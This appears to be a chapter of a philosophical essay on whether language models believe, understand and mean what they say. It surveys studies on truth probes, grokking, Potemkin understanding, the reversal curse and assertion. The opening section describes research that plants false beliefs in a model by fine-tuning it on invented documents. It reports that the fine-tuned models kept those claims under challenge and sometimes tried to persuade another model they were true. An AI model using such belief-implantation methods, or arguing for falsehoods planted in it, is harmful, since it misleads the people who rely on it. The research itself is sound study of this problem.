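A model learns a coin's bias within one conversation. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied beliefs meant to last longer. They tried to make a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, believe 24 false claims, then tested how far it treated them like what it had learned in its original training. Some claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Others conflicted with basic science, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

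They compared three methods. In the first, they put a persuasive description of the claim into the context, choosing the best of twenty versions. In the second, they altered particular weights with AlphaEdit, a technique designed to change one association at a time. In the third, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

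Their tests of generality use tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it directly. If a model believes that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven, what it says about safety in commercial bakeries, and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Prompting and fine-tuning passed these tests for most claims. AlphaEdit did not, because it often changed one consequence of a claim and left the others unchanged.

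The researchers tested how robustly models held a false claim after prompting or fine-tuning. They told the model that some of its training had been false and asked it to answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while fine-tuned models mostly kept it unless it was one of the most implausible. The fine-tuned models sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model that the claim was true. Making a fine-tuned reasoning model think for longer had almost no effect.

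Slocum and colleagues count this stubbornness in favour of belief because they are comparing implanted claims with what the model already knows, and we wouldn't want it to give up the correct baking temperature just because someone argued well against it. The tests show that fine-tuning can entrench a claim much as ordinary training does. They don't settle whether the model can revise either kind of claim rationally. Helton holds that a state must be open to revision to be a belief at all, and the opponent in these tests was pointing out real contradictions.

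Some of the results resemble Schwitzgebel's in-between cases, such as that of Ellen and the Spanish nouns. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Believe It or Not* may also overstate how widely the effects of such training spread. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitudes that models expressed when asked directly, but not what they did in other tasks. However, training may affect attitudes to factory farming differently from beliefs about ovens.

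### What a truth probe finds

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations by training a probe to tell true sentences from false ones. A probe that does this well may or may not have found what the model believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, say that a representation must meet four conditions to count as belief-like, each of which it may meet to a greater or lesser degree:

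- Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent, does not change when someone rewords a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, as a believer relies on a belief, in working out what to say.

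A probe can classify sentences accurately by detecting a property other than truth. Researchers need to train it on sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and most of the true ones are also easy to check online and accepted by most people in the West, so the probe might be detecting either of those properties. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly". The probes classified over 80 per cent of sentences correctly on a set of common facts, but when the set included negations such as "Penguins cannot fly", they classified only 40 to 60 per cent correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

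We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence does not establish belief, however, because the sentences that are true in a fictional world are also consistent with one another, and a model could represent what happens in that world without believing any of it. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating truths from falsehoods may differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities.

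Researchers have to intervene on a representation to establish that the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and then asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. A probe that only reads the activations cannot show this, so the Othello researchers also edited them.

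In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a standard truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, after both prompting and fine-tuning. But only the prompted models often gave up the claims in an argument, so the probe alone would not have distinguished the two groups of models.

The researchers then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from all truths, including truths implanted in the same way. It identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning. Even when it succeeded, the model may not have disbelieved the claim. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected a trace of that wording.

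Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that anyone could find stable beliefs in language models from behaviour alone, partly because models cannot collect their winnings and may not care about money. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt. The strongest models accepted and refused bets for imaginary points much as one would predict from their other answers, which is more consistent than Herrmann and Levinstein had reason to expect. This consistency may still come from different internal representations in different domains, rather than from a single representation used in all of them.

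### Whether a model ought to be coherent

It is irrational for a person to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model that gives both answers is irrational too, or whether it is arational, like a toaster, meaning that no standards of rationality apply to it.

Their answer depends on how the model was trained. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false is not a mistake. A model that has only learned to continue text is trained to match text that is full of contradictions, so a state that helps it reproduce them serves its purpose. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model does not generally have beliefs, even if its states represent the world, and that nothing requires it to be coherent. If developers then reward the model for being truthful, its states may acquire truth as their aim, and inconsistent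 states cannot all achieve that aim.

For degrees of belief, they rely on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in its negation. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, and adding the results. The total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether p is true or false, while credences of 0.5 in each would give 0.5 in both cases. So a model that aims at the truth could have done better whether or not p is true. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved on in this way.

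It is less clear that fine-tuning gives a model the aim of truth. Human raters reward answers they believe are true, but also answers that are helpful or concise. Their beliefs may be false, a difficulty that Hofweber and colleagues mention but leave open. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that a fine-tuned model may still be under pressure to match the contradictory text it first learned from. If the model contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it has failed to tell the truth or succeeded in matching that text. Smolin and Wilder's test avoids this problem because it checks only whether the answers fit together, not whether they ought to.

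Hofweber and colleagues think that norms about revising beliefs do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that cannot perceive anything. They think fine-tuning and editing change a model from outside and give it no reason to change its mind. But they allow that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who lists 64 coin tosses is likewise telling the model something. In the coin experiments, Qwen3-32B revised its estimate of how many heads to expect when it was given further tosses. It gave the same 64 tosses the weight of 24 when they were listed one by one and the weight of 128 when it was given only the totals. If a list of tosses can be evidence for a model, at least one of these weights was a mistake.

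## Experiments on whether a correct answer shows understanding

A pupil who says that seven eights are fifty-six may have worked it out or recalled it from memory. If she can also multiply numbers she has never seen together, she has the general ability, but she may still have recalled this answer, as most adults who can multiply do. We usually can't find out which a person did, but researchers have come close to finding out whether a very small neural network calculated its answers or recalled them.

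### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network, built like a tiny language model, to add numbers "modulo 113". This is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. They repeatedly showed the network 30 per cent of these sums with their answers, and kept the rest for testing.

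The network soon answered all the training sums correctly but still did badly on new ones, so it had memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the new sums right too. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number n into a set of angles. At frequency k, the angle is k × n/113 of a full turn.
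2. It adds the angles of the two numbers a and b, using the school formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when the angle of c matches the total:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

At frequency 1, the number 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which points the same way as 41.4 degrees, the angle of 13. The network never has to subtract 113, because angles repeat every 360 degrees. But at this frequency 13 scores 1 and its neighbour 12 scores 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The network used five higher frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 each score about −2.

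### Two ways to get 13

Suppose 55 + 71 was one of the training sums. The network would have answered 13 from memory early in training and 13 by adding angles at the end, so the answer alone could not show which method it used. To separate the two methods, the researchers deleted the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how well it still did on the training sums. The deletion should make the network fail on sums it answers by adding angles, but not on sums it answers from memory.

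| Passes through the training sums | Training sums | New sums | Training sums without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | Soon right | Mostly wrong | Improving |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Right | Mostly wrong | Getting worse |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Right | Suddenly right | Poor |

During the middle stage, the network's answers to the training sums stayed the same, but the way it produced them gradually changed. The old and new methods both contributed to the answers during this stage.

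At that stage, "the network is adding 55 and 71" would have been a mixed statement. It could have been false even if the network had the general method, because this answer might still have come from memory, just as "it is migrating" could be false of the swallow fleeing the hawk. Giving the network more sums would not show whether this answer came from memory. Deleting the five frequencies while it answered this sum would be a much better test.

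Nanda and colleagues averaged their measurements over all the training sums, and the network had largely lost its memorised answers by the end of training. Their results therefore show two methods side by side in a network that is still learning, but not in a finished network that can work out every sum and still recites a few. A large language model that has read "7 × 8 = 56" thousands of times may well recite that answer even though it could work it out, as most adults do.

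The experiment also shows that a network can have a general ability and still give wrong answers, as this one did shortly before the jump. When the researchers deleted everything except the five frequencies, performance began to improve well before the intact network got better at new sums. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends this work to other mathematical operations, the memorised solution acts as noise that heavily hampers the general one.

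The network lost its memorised answers because of weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Thousands of separate answers need larger weights than one compact method does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports that this explanation led to two predictions, which experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has found the general method loses it when researchers continue training it on far fewer sums, because a short list can be memorised with small weights. In "semi-grokking", memorising and the general method need weights of about the same size, and the network generalises only partly. Ungrokking means that a network can lose the general method while still answering every sum it trains on correctly.

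Networks can also learn different general methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work that found some networks using a "Clock" algorithm like the one above and others using a different one called "Pizza". Two networks may give the same answers to all 12,769 sums, and have the same ability in any ordinary sense, but use different mechanisms.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

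Nobody has yet found the mechanism behind a large model's use of the word "haiku", so researchers usually have to test for understanding by varying the questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why we accept exam results when a student answers only a few of the questions an examiner could set. We accept them because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

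"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions such that any person who answers all of them correctly has understood the concept. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from f* on some other text. Exams written for people are therefore a poor test of models, unless models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

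The researchers used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as Pareto optimality; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to use each concept in three kinds of task: judging whether something was an example of it, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

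The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged about 27 per cent of the examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and failed about 40 per cent of each of the writing and editing tasks. (The published rate for judging examples is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that 1 would mean guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake.

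The teacher would be puzzled if he heard a pupil do all this. But results varied widely around the averages. No model failed more than 27 per cent of the tasks that involved writing an example of a psychological bias, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every task that involved writing an example in game theory. Some of those game theory tasks asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no number used twice, which someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get wrong.

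Other features of the study also make the figures hard to interpret:

- The researchers did not measure how often people who can define the concepts fail the same tasks. They printed examples of errors that they think such people would not make, but chose them for that purpose.
- For the biases, the correct answer was the majority verdict of three psychologists on whether the author of a Reddit post showed, say, naive cynicism. Some of the models' errors may be disagreements about borderline posts.
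- Haikus, anapests and slant rhymes depend on sound, but the models received text as tokens. A person who has been deaf from birth may understand what a rhyme is and still miss one.

Using a definition as the keystone is also doubtful for people. Ryle's child who can only recite her tables has barely begun to learn them, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a student who states the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has used it a few times. They therefore simulated longer keystones, which required a model to give the definition and judge several examples correctly. Models that passed these did only modestly better on further examples. This is a better reason for concern than the gap between defining and applying, because a teacher who had seen a pupil apply a concept correctly several times would expect her to keep doing so.

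### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent misconception, such as that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or no settled view. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted itself in only 2 per cent.

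The researchers conclude that models' failures come partly from incoherence. That fits GPT-4o but not DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were almost always consistent with each other, yet which failed 39 per cent of the writing tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. Either DeepSeek-R1 had consistent misconceptions or it understood the concepts and found the tasks hard, and its consistency is compatible with both explanations.

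A further test replaced the human markers with the model itself. The model answered an exam question, wrote five related questions, answered those, and marked the answers. It also marked answers into which it had deliberately put errors. Its marks differed from the expected ones in about 31 per cent of cases. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its own errors. But it is a lower bound only if every wrong mark comes from a misunderstanding. In one of their examples, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this as wrong. Many people who understand what a cousin is would have to work this out on paper, so the wrong mark may not show a misunderstanding.

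### Tom Cruise's mother

The reversal curse is a narrower failure that is harder to attribute to task difficulty. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", each reworded thirty times. When asked questions like "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", the model gave the right name 96.7 per cent of the time. When asked questions like "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?", it gave the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. When training always put the name first, the model never produced the correct name from the description, and it gave that name no higher a probability than a random one.

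A related pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son when asked. Berglund and colleagues treat this result as tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on.

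The models could infer that B is A when "A is B" was in the context, so they did not lack the logic. The failure came from how training had changed their weights. The researchers suggest that learning to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" changes how a model represents Tom Cruise but need not change how it represents Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

Later work supports this kind of explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learned to predict the next token, with GLM, which learned to fill gaps using the text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80 per cent of the time and Llama was never right. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem remained in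 models trained on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare even in that much text. They greatly reduced it by training on each text a second time in reverse order, with names left intact.

Articles about the reversal curse have used Mary Lee Pfeiffer as an example since 2023, so a newer model may be able to name her son because its training data includes the fact in both directions. A correct answer therefore does not show that the curse is gone. A fair test needs facts that appear in the training data in only one order.

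It is hard to say what GPT-4 believed about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother. Someone who asked it only about Cruise would have credited it with a standing belief about who his mother was, while someone who asked only about her would have concluded that it had no information about her. People also recall things more easily in one direction. For example, they can recite the alphabet backwards, but only slowly. Berglund and colleagues, however, know of no human case as extreme as the one they found.

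### Giving the right reason

When someone does something well and can explain why it worked, we usually take both as signs of understanding. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether the two go together in a language model. He gave the model two engineering problems, and at each step it had to give an explanation of what was happening and choose a change to make.

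In one problem, the model tried to make code run faster by choosing settings for a compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for a computer. It was given only rough summaries of what the processor was doing. In the other, it adjusted the training of a neural network and had direct information about how that training was going. Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as the explanation implied.

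| | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

On one program, the model predicted that its changes would reduce how often the processor fetched data from slower memory. The program got slightly faster, by 1.3 per cent at best, but the number of fetches hardly changed. While training a network, the model correctly attributed unstable training to its previous change. It then applied a standard remedy, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

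Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference comes from how much the model could observe. When it could observe little, it relied on rules of thumb from its training, which often worked, but it was wrong about why. It could identify the problem when it had plenty to observe, but sometimes could not fix it.

Two problems are enough to show that a model can act well and explain badly, or the reverse. They can't show that observability causes the mismatch, because the problems also differed in other ways. The compiler had 12 settings and the network 24, and programmers have had decades to work out rules of thumb for compilers. Chacón Sartori acknowledges that he did not vary observability within either problem and that he used only one type of model. He also allows for an error of 10 to 15 percentage points in the scores for explanations. He did not measure how coherent the explanations were,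 but assumed they were coherent because the model had to set them out in a fixed format.

The result for network training is also weak evidence against understanding. A doctor who recognises a disease but prescribes a treatment that fails may still understand the disease very well. The compiler result is more worrying. Ryle's inventors of jokes show that people can have a skill without being able to explain it correctly, but the model, unlike them, offered an explanation anyway. Chacón Sartori notes that people do this too. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people confidently gave reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with how they had chosen.

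He argues that we should credit a system with understanding only if its explanation is coherent, fits the facts, and is the basis for its action. His percentages do not measure whether the last condition is met. The model may have chosen a compiler setting because of its mistaken theory and been right by luck, like the archer whose arrow was blown back on course by a second gust. Or it may have chosen the setting for a reason unrelated to the theory. A researcher could test this by changing the theory stated in the context before the model chooses, and checking whether its choice changes.

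### The case for looking inside

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that the contents of a model can tell us whether it understands something. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand a subject is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they look for mechanisms that make such connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

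- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and on photographs of it. When they forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude said that it was the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things as they are in fact connected, and keeps up with changes. The model that learned Othello from lists of moves tracked the board in this way. It also predicted legal moves in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.
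- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule that unites them. Their main example is the network that adds modulo 113.

This approach can reveal what no list of answers could, such as that Block's machine only looks up its answers in a table. It is also suited to finding out which mechanism produced a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz stress that sophisticated mechanisms in a model work alongside crude ones rather than replacing them. For example, Neel Nanda and colleagues noticed that the Othello model seemed to rely less on its representation of the board in the last few moves of a game. They suggested that simpler shortcuts may be enough once the board is nearly full. Even if all the model's moves were legal, "it is following the game" would be true of the opening and doubtful at the end.

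The strongest evidence comes from the smallest systems. The Othello board has only 64 squares, and the adding network only does addition. Beckmann and Queloz cite similar mechanisms in commercial models, including one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to tell when a line of text is nearly full, but these cover a small part of what such models do. Forcing a feature to ten times its maximum shows what it can do at that extreme, but doesn't show how the model normally uses it.

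A mechanism may also not be enough for understanding. A pocket calculator follows a correct rule for addition, but hardly anyone thinks it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers put the rule into the calculator, whereas the network found its own. Yet if an engineer copied the network's final weights into a new machine, that machine would add in the same way without having found the rule itself. The network and the calculator both lack range, since neither can work out how many toes there are in a room with six people or notice that a shopkeeper has given the wrong change.

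### How wide the range must be

The most demanding answer is the formal definition that Mancoridis and colleagues use, which requires a correct verdict on every relevant text. A poet who once miscounted the syllables of "fire" would therefore not understand what a haiku is. They presumably mean to ignore such slips in people. If so, they should also ignore them in models, and someone has to decide which of a model's errors are slips.

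Ryle required much less, since his careful driver need only be ready for some of the other emergencies that might arise. That standard is too weak for arithmetic, because the network could already do more than 3,800 sums from memory alone. Memorising a thousand more would not have brought it closer to being able to add. Its failures mattered because the sums it got wrong did not differ from the ones it got right in any way relevant to addition. The researchers had just left them out of the training data. Similarly, the order in which a sentence names a mother and her child makes no difference to who the mother is.

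This suggests that the range of tasks an ascription covers depends on what we are ascribing. Saying that a model can do a certain kind of sum implies that it can do new sums of that kind, but not that it can count toes. Saying that it understands addition implies that it can count toes too. It doesn't imply that the model can cope with everything, just as we don't expect everyone who knows French to be able to translate a technical treatise.

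Failures that have nothing to do with the subject are harder to interpret, since people have those too. An adult who adds easily may get stuck when asked to add LXXI and LV. We don't conclude that she can't add, partly because we expect her to succeed if she has time to convert the Roman numerals. It would be unfair to deny a model the same time. A model that must answer at once is like a person who has to shout out the first number that occurs to her.

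### A missing ability or a masked one

When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or something may be stopping it from using the ability, as foam stops a fragile glass from breaking. We can test this by removing the suspected obstacle and trying again, but the test is fair only if the change doesn't also give the model the ability it lacked.

The adding network passes this test, because deleting everything except the five frequencies improved its answers shortly before the jump, and the deletion added nothing to the network. The researchers chose the frequencies by studying the finished network, but this choice did not itself supply the answers, since the same deletion did not help in the first 1,400 training passes, when the network had only memorised. The general method must have developed after those passes, and the memorised answers were masking it.

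GPT-3 seems to lack the link from description to name for the invented celebrities. A person who can't recall a friend's name may still be able to pick it out of a list. If GPT-3 had similarly stored the link but failed to retrieve it, we might expect the right name to be at least slightly more probable than a random one, but it was not. Putting the original sentence into the context does produce the right answer, but only because it gives the model the fact again.

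The case of GPT-4 and Mary Lee Pfeiffer falls somewhere in between. A model that can write out its reasoning might find her son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother until it reaches Tom Cruise. It would have answered from what was already in its weights, but in many steps, much as people find the letter before Q by reciting the alphabet from the beginning. Whether we say it knew all along whose mother she was may depend on how many steps we allow. Audi had the same trouble separating a disposition to believe from the mere capacity to work something out.

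GPT-4o may have had a masked ability to rhyme when it produced the bad rhyme. It identified the word as not rhyming, so it had some of what it needed, but it had to choose each word before the whole verse was available to it. A researcher could test this by letting it write a draft, then check and correct it. An instruction to check the draft contains no information about rhyme, so if the final version rhymed, the model would already have had the ability. If it rhymed only after the instructions included a finished ABAB verse, we could be less sure, as we would be about a pupil who can solve a problem only after her teacher has solved a similar one on the board.

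## Whether a language model means what it says

People can understand a sentence and say it without meaning it, as actors do. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that it gave her the wrong train time, and it replies that it is sorry and should have checked. She may think that the words on her screen are meaningless marks that happen to look like English. She may think that the words have their usual meaning but that the chatbot means nothing by them, as a parrot means nothing by "good morning". Or she may think that the chatbot is apologising insincerely, without being sorry.

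She would be denying a different claim in each case, and each claim covers more than the moment of speaking:

| Claim | About the moment | About other circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The words have a meaning | Something produces these words | Speakers of the language use such words in certain ways |
| The speaker means something by them | She produces them with a certain intention | She would correct a listener who took them differently |
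| The speaker is sincere | She says what she thinks or feels | She would say the same if she had nothing to gain, and would act on it |

The last claim need not cover the distant future. "He meant it at the time" is a fair defence of a man who promised to give up smoking and started again a month later, but a poor one if he had already ordered more cigarettes when he promised. Juliet, the professor who does not treat her students in line with her views, is sincere when she argues that the races are equal, although she lacks much of the readiness that belief involves.

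### "I meant him to write 1002"

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But the teacher probably never thought about that step when he told the pupil to add 2, and if he did, there were endless other steps he did not think about.

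Wittgenstein says in section 187 that the teacher's remark is nevertheless correct. It means something like "if someone had asked me then what comes after 1000, I would have said 1002". He compares this to saying that one would have jumped in if a certain person had fallen into the water. In sections 692 and 693 he asks how we can judge what someone meant by a rule. One criterion is that the person has mastered arithmetic and taught the series in the usual way. He adds that we may call meaning a mental activity only in the sense that butter is active when its price rises.

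So the teacher's remark, like "Now I can go on", covers far more steps than anyone has in mind. The conditional doesn't always show what someone meant, though. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a parent asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The parent can say "I didn't mean that sort of game" without having thought of dice beforehand. But if the friend had taught them a card game with sweets as stakes, the parent might have had to decide only then whether it was acceptable, and in that case her answer would not show what she had meant.

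### Intentions and commitments

Paul Grice's "Meaning" (1957) explains what a speaker means by her intentions. On his account, when a speaker tells someone something, she intends

1. that her listener should come to believe it,
2. that he should recognise that she intends this, and
3. that this recognition should be part of his reason for believing it.

Grice illustrates the third condition with a man who wants Mr X to know that Mrs X is having an affair. If the man shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X with her lover, Mr X will draw his own conclusion, whatever the man intended. If the man draws a picture of them instead, Mr X learns of the affair only by recognising that the man is trying to tell him something.

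An intention of this kind is present when the speaker speaks, but it need not be a conscious thought. Grice denied that he was filling conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". If a man shouts for a pump at a fire, we know from what he is trying to do that he doesn't mean a bicycle pump, even if he never thought of bicycle pumps. Grice is therefore closer to Wittgenstein than the word "intention" suggests. But for Grice the intention explains what the speaker says, because she acts on it, whereas Wittgenstein is content to say what she would have answered if asked.

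Other philosophers explain assertion by the commitments it creates. Someone who asserts that the last bus has gone commits himself to defending the claim if challenged, not contradicting it, and withdrawing it if it proves wrong. Being committed to doing these things differs from being ready to do them. A swindler who will vanish before anyone can challenge him is not ready to defend what he says, but he has still committed himself to it, and his victims can rightly complain. We therefore have to ask both whether a chatbot would defend what it says and whether anyone is answerable for it.

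### Photocopies and new names

Words can have meaning even if whatever produced them meant nothing by them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the example of a page from a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied. The name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, though nobody intended to make a copy. They call this derivative meaning, because it depends on the meaning of a text that someone with beliefs and intentions wrote.

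Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a simple program that swaps the names in sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program takes its names from human texts and reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. A program that picked single words at random might print the same sentence by a fluke, but they deny that the result would mean anything as a whole. A language model is more like the first program. It produces intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and would produce gibberish if it had been trained on gibberish.

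On this view, the chatbot's apology has its ordinary meaning even if the chatbot, like a photocopier, is not a speaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) disagree in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. But if the biographer's intentions are enough to give the photocopy meaning, we need a reason why the intentions of millions of writers are not enough to give meaning to the outputs of a model trained on their work.

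Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the comparison with photocopiers. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a new name for that person, and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited that reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. They suggest a harder version in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, so the things named are also new.

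One could look for the missing intention in some person, and they consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning. But models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text, and could probably do the task.
- The model's creators, as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to stand for temperatures. But the same model might have come from a team that only wanted to measure how probable sentences are.
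- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising reply, but a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has blown into the sand just as well, and that sentence is meaningless.

A simpler explanation would be that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. An interpretationist would take the success of this explanation as direct evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They make the argument conditional on models reliably succeeding at such tasks, which they expected but did not test at scale.

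A convincing description is also weak evidence of what the model meant when it coined the name. Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, but the most famous one was by Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. Shanahan et al.'s "Role play with large language models" discusses a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object for a guessing game. If the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. Similarly, one could save the conversation at the point where GPT-4 first wrote "Marion Starlight" and continue it many times. If some continuations described Marie Antoinette, GPT-4 did not yet mean Robespierre by the name in the way that the teacher already meant "1002".

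Some models settle on a topic early. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave models prompts such as "Think of a historical figure", fifty times each. In all eight subject areas, the answers of a model fine-tuned for conversation clustered on far fewer topics than the base model's. A fine-tuned model can thus be ready to write about a particular person before it produces a word, though this readiness may only be a fixed habit of choosing that person.

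### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Even a speaker with intentions may say something without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) mentions someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. He may well believe the sentence and be ready to defend it if asked, but he isn't telling anybody about Chad, because that readiness has nothing to do with why he is speaking. He isn't exercising it, just as the swallow that is ready to migrate isn't exercising its readiness when it flees a hawk.

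Williams and Bayne think there is a serious case that chatbots make assertions. Developers and users want chatbots to be informative, and chatbots would not be so widely used if they were not. People also distinguish between a chatbot's modes of speech, since they complain about a false statement in an answer to a factual question but not about one in a short story. And unlike a talking clock, a chatbot will often defend what it has said, explain its reasons, and retract a claim when someone shows that it is unsupported.

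The objections they collect correspond to the conditions above. A chatbot may not understand its words, or may lack the beliefs and intentions that assertion requires. A speaker can insincerely assert something she doesn't believe, but perhaps she must be capable of believing or disbelieving it. Grice's conditions require more, because she must also have intentions about what her listener will believe and why.

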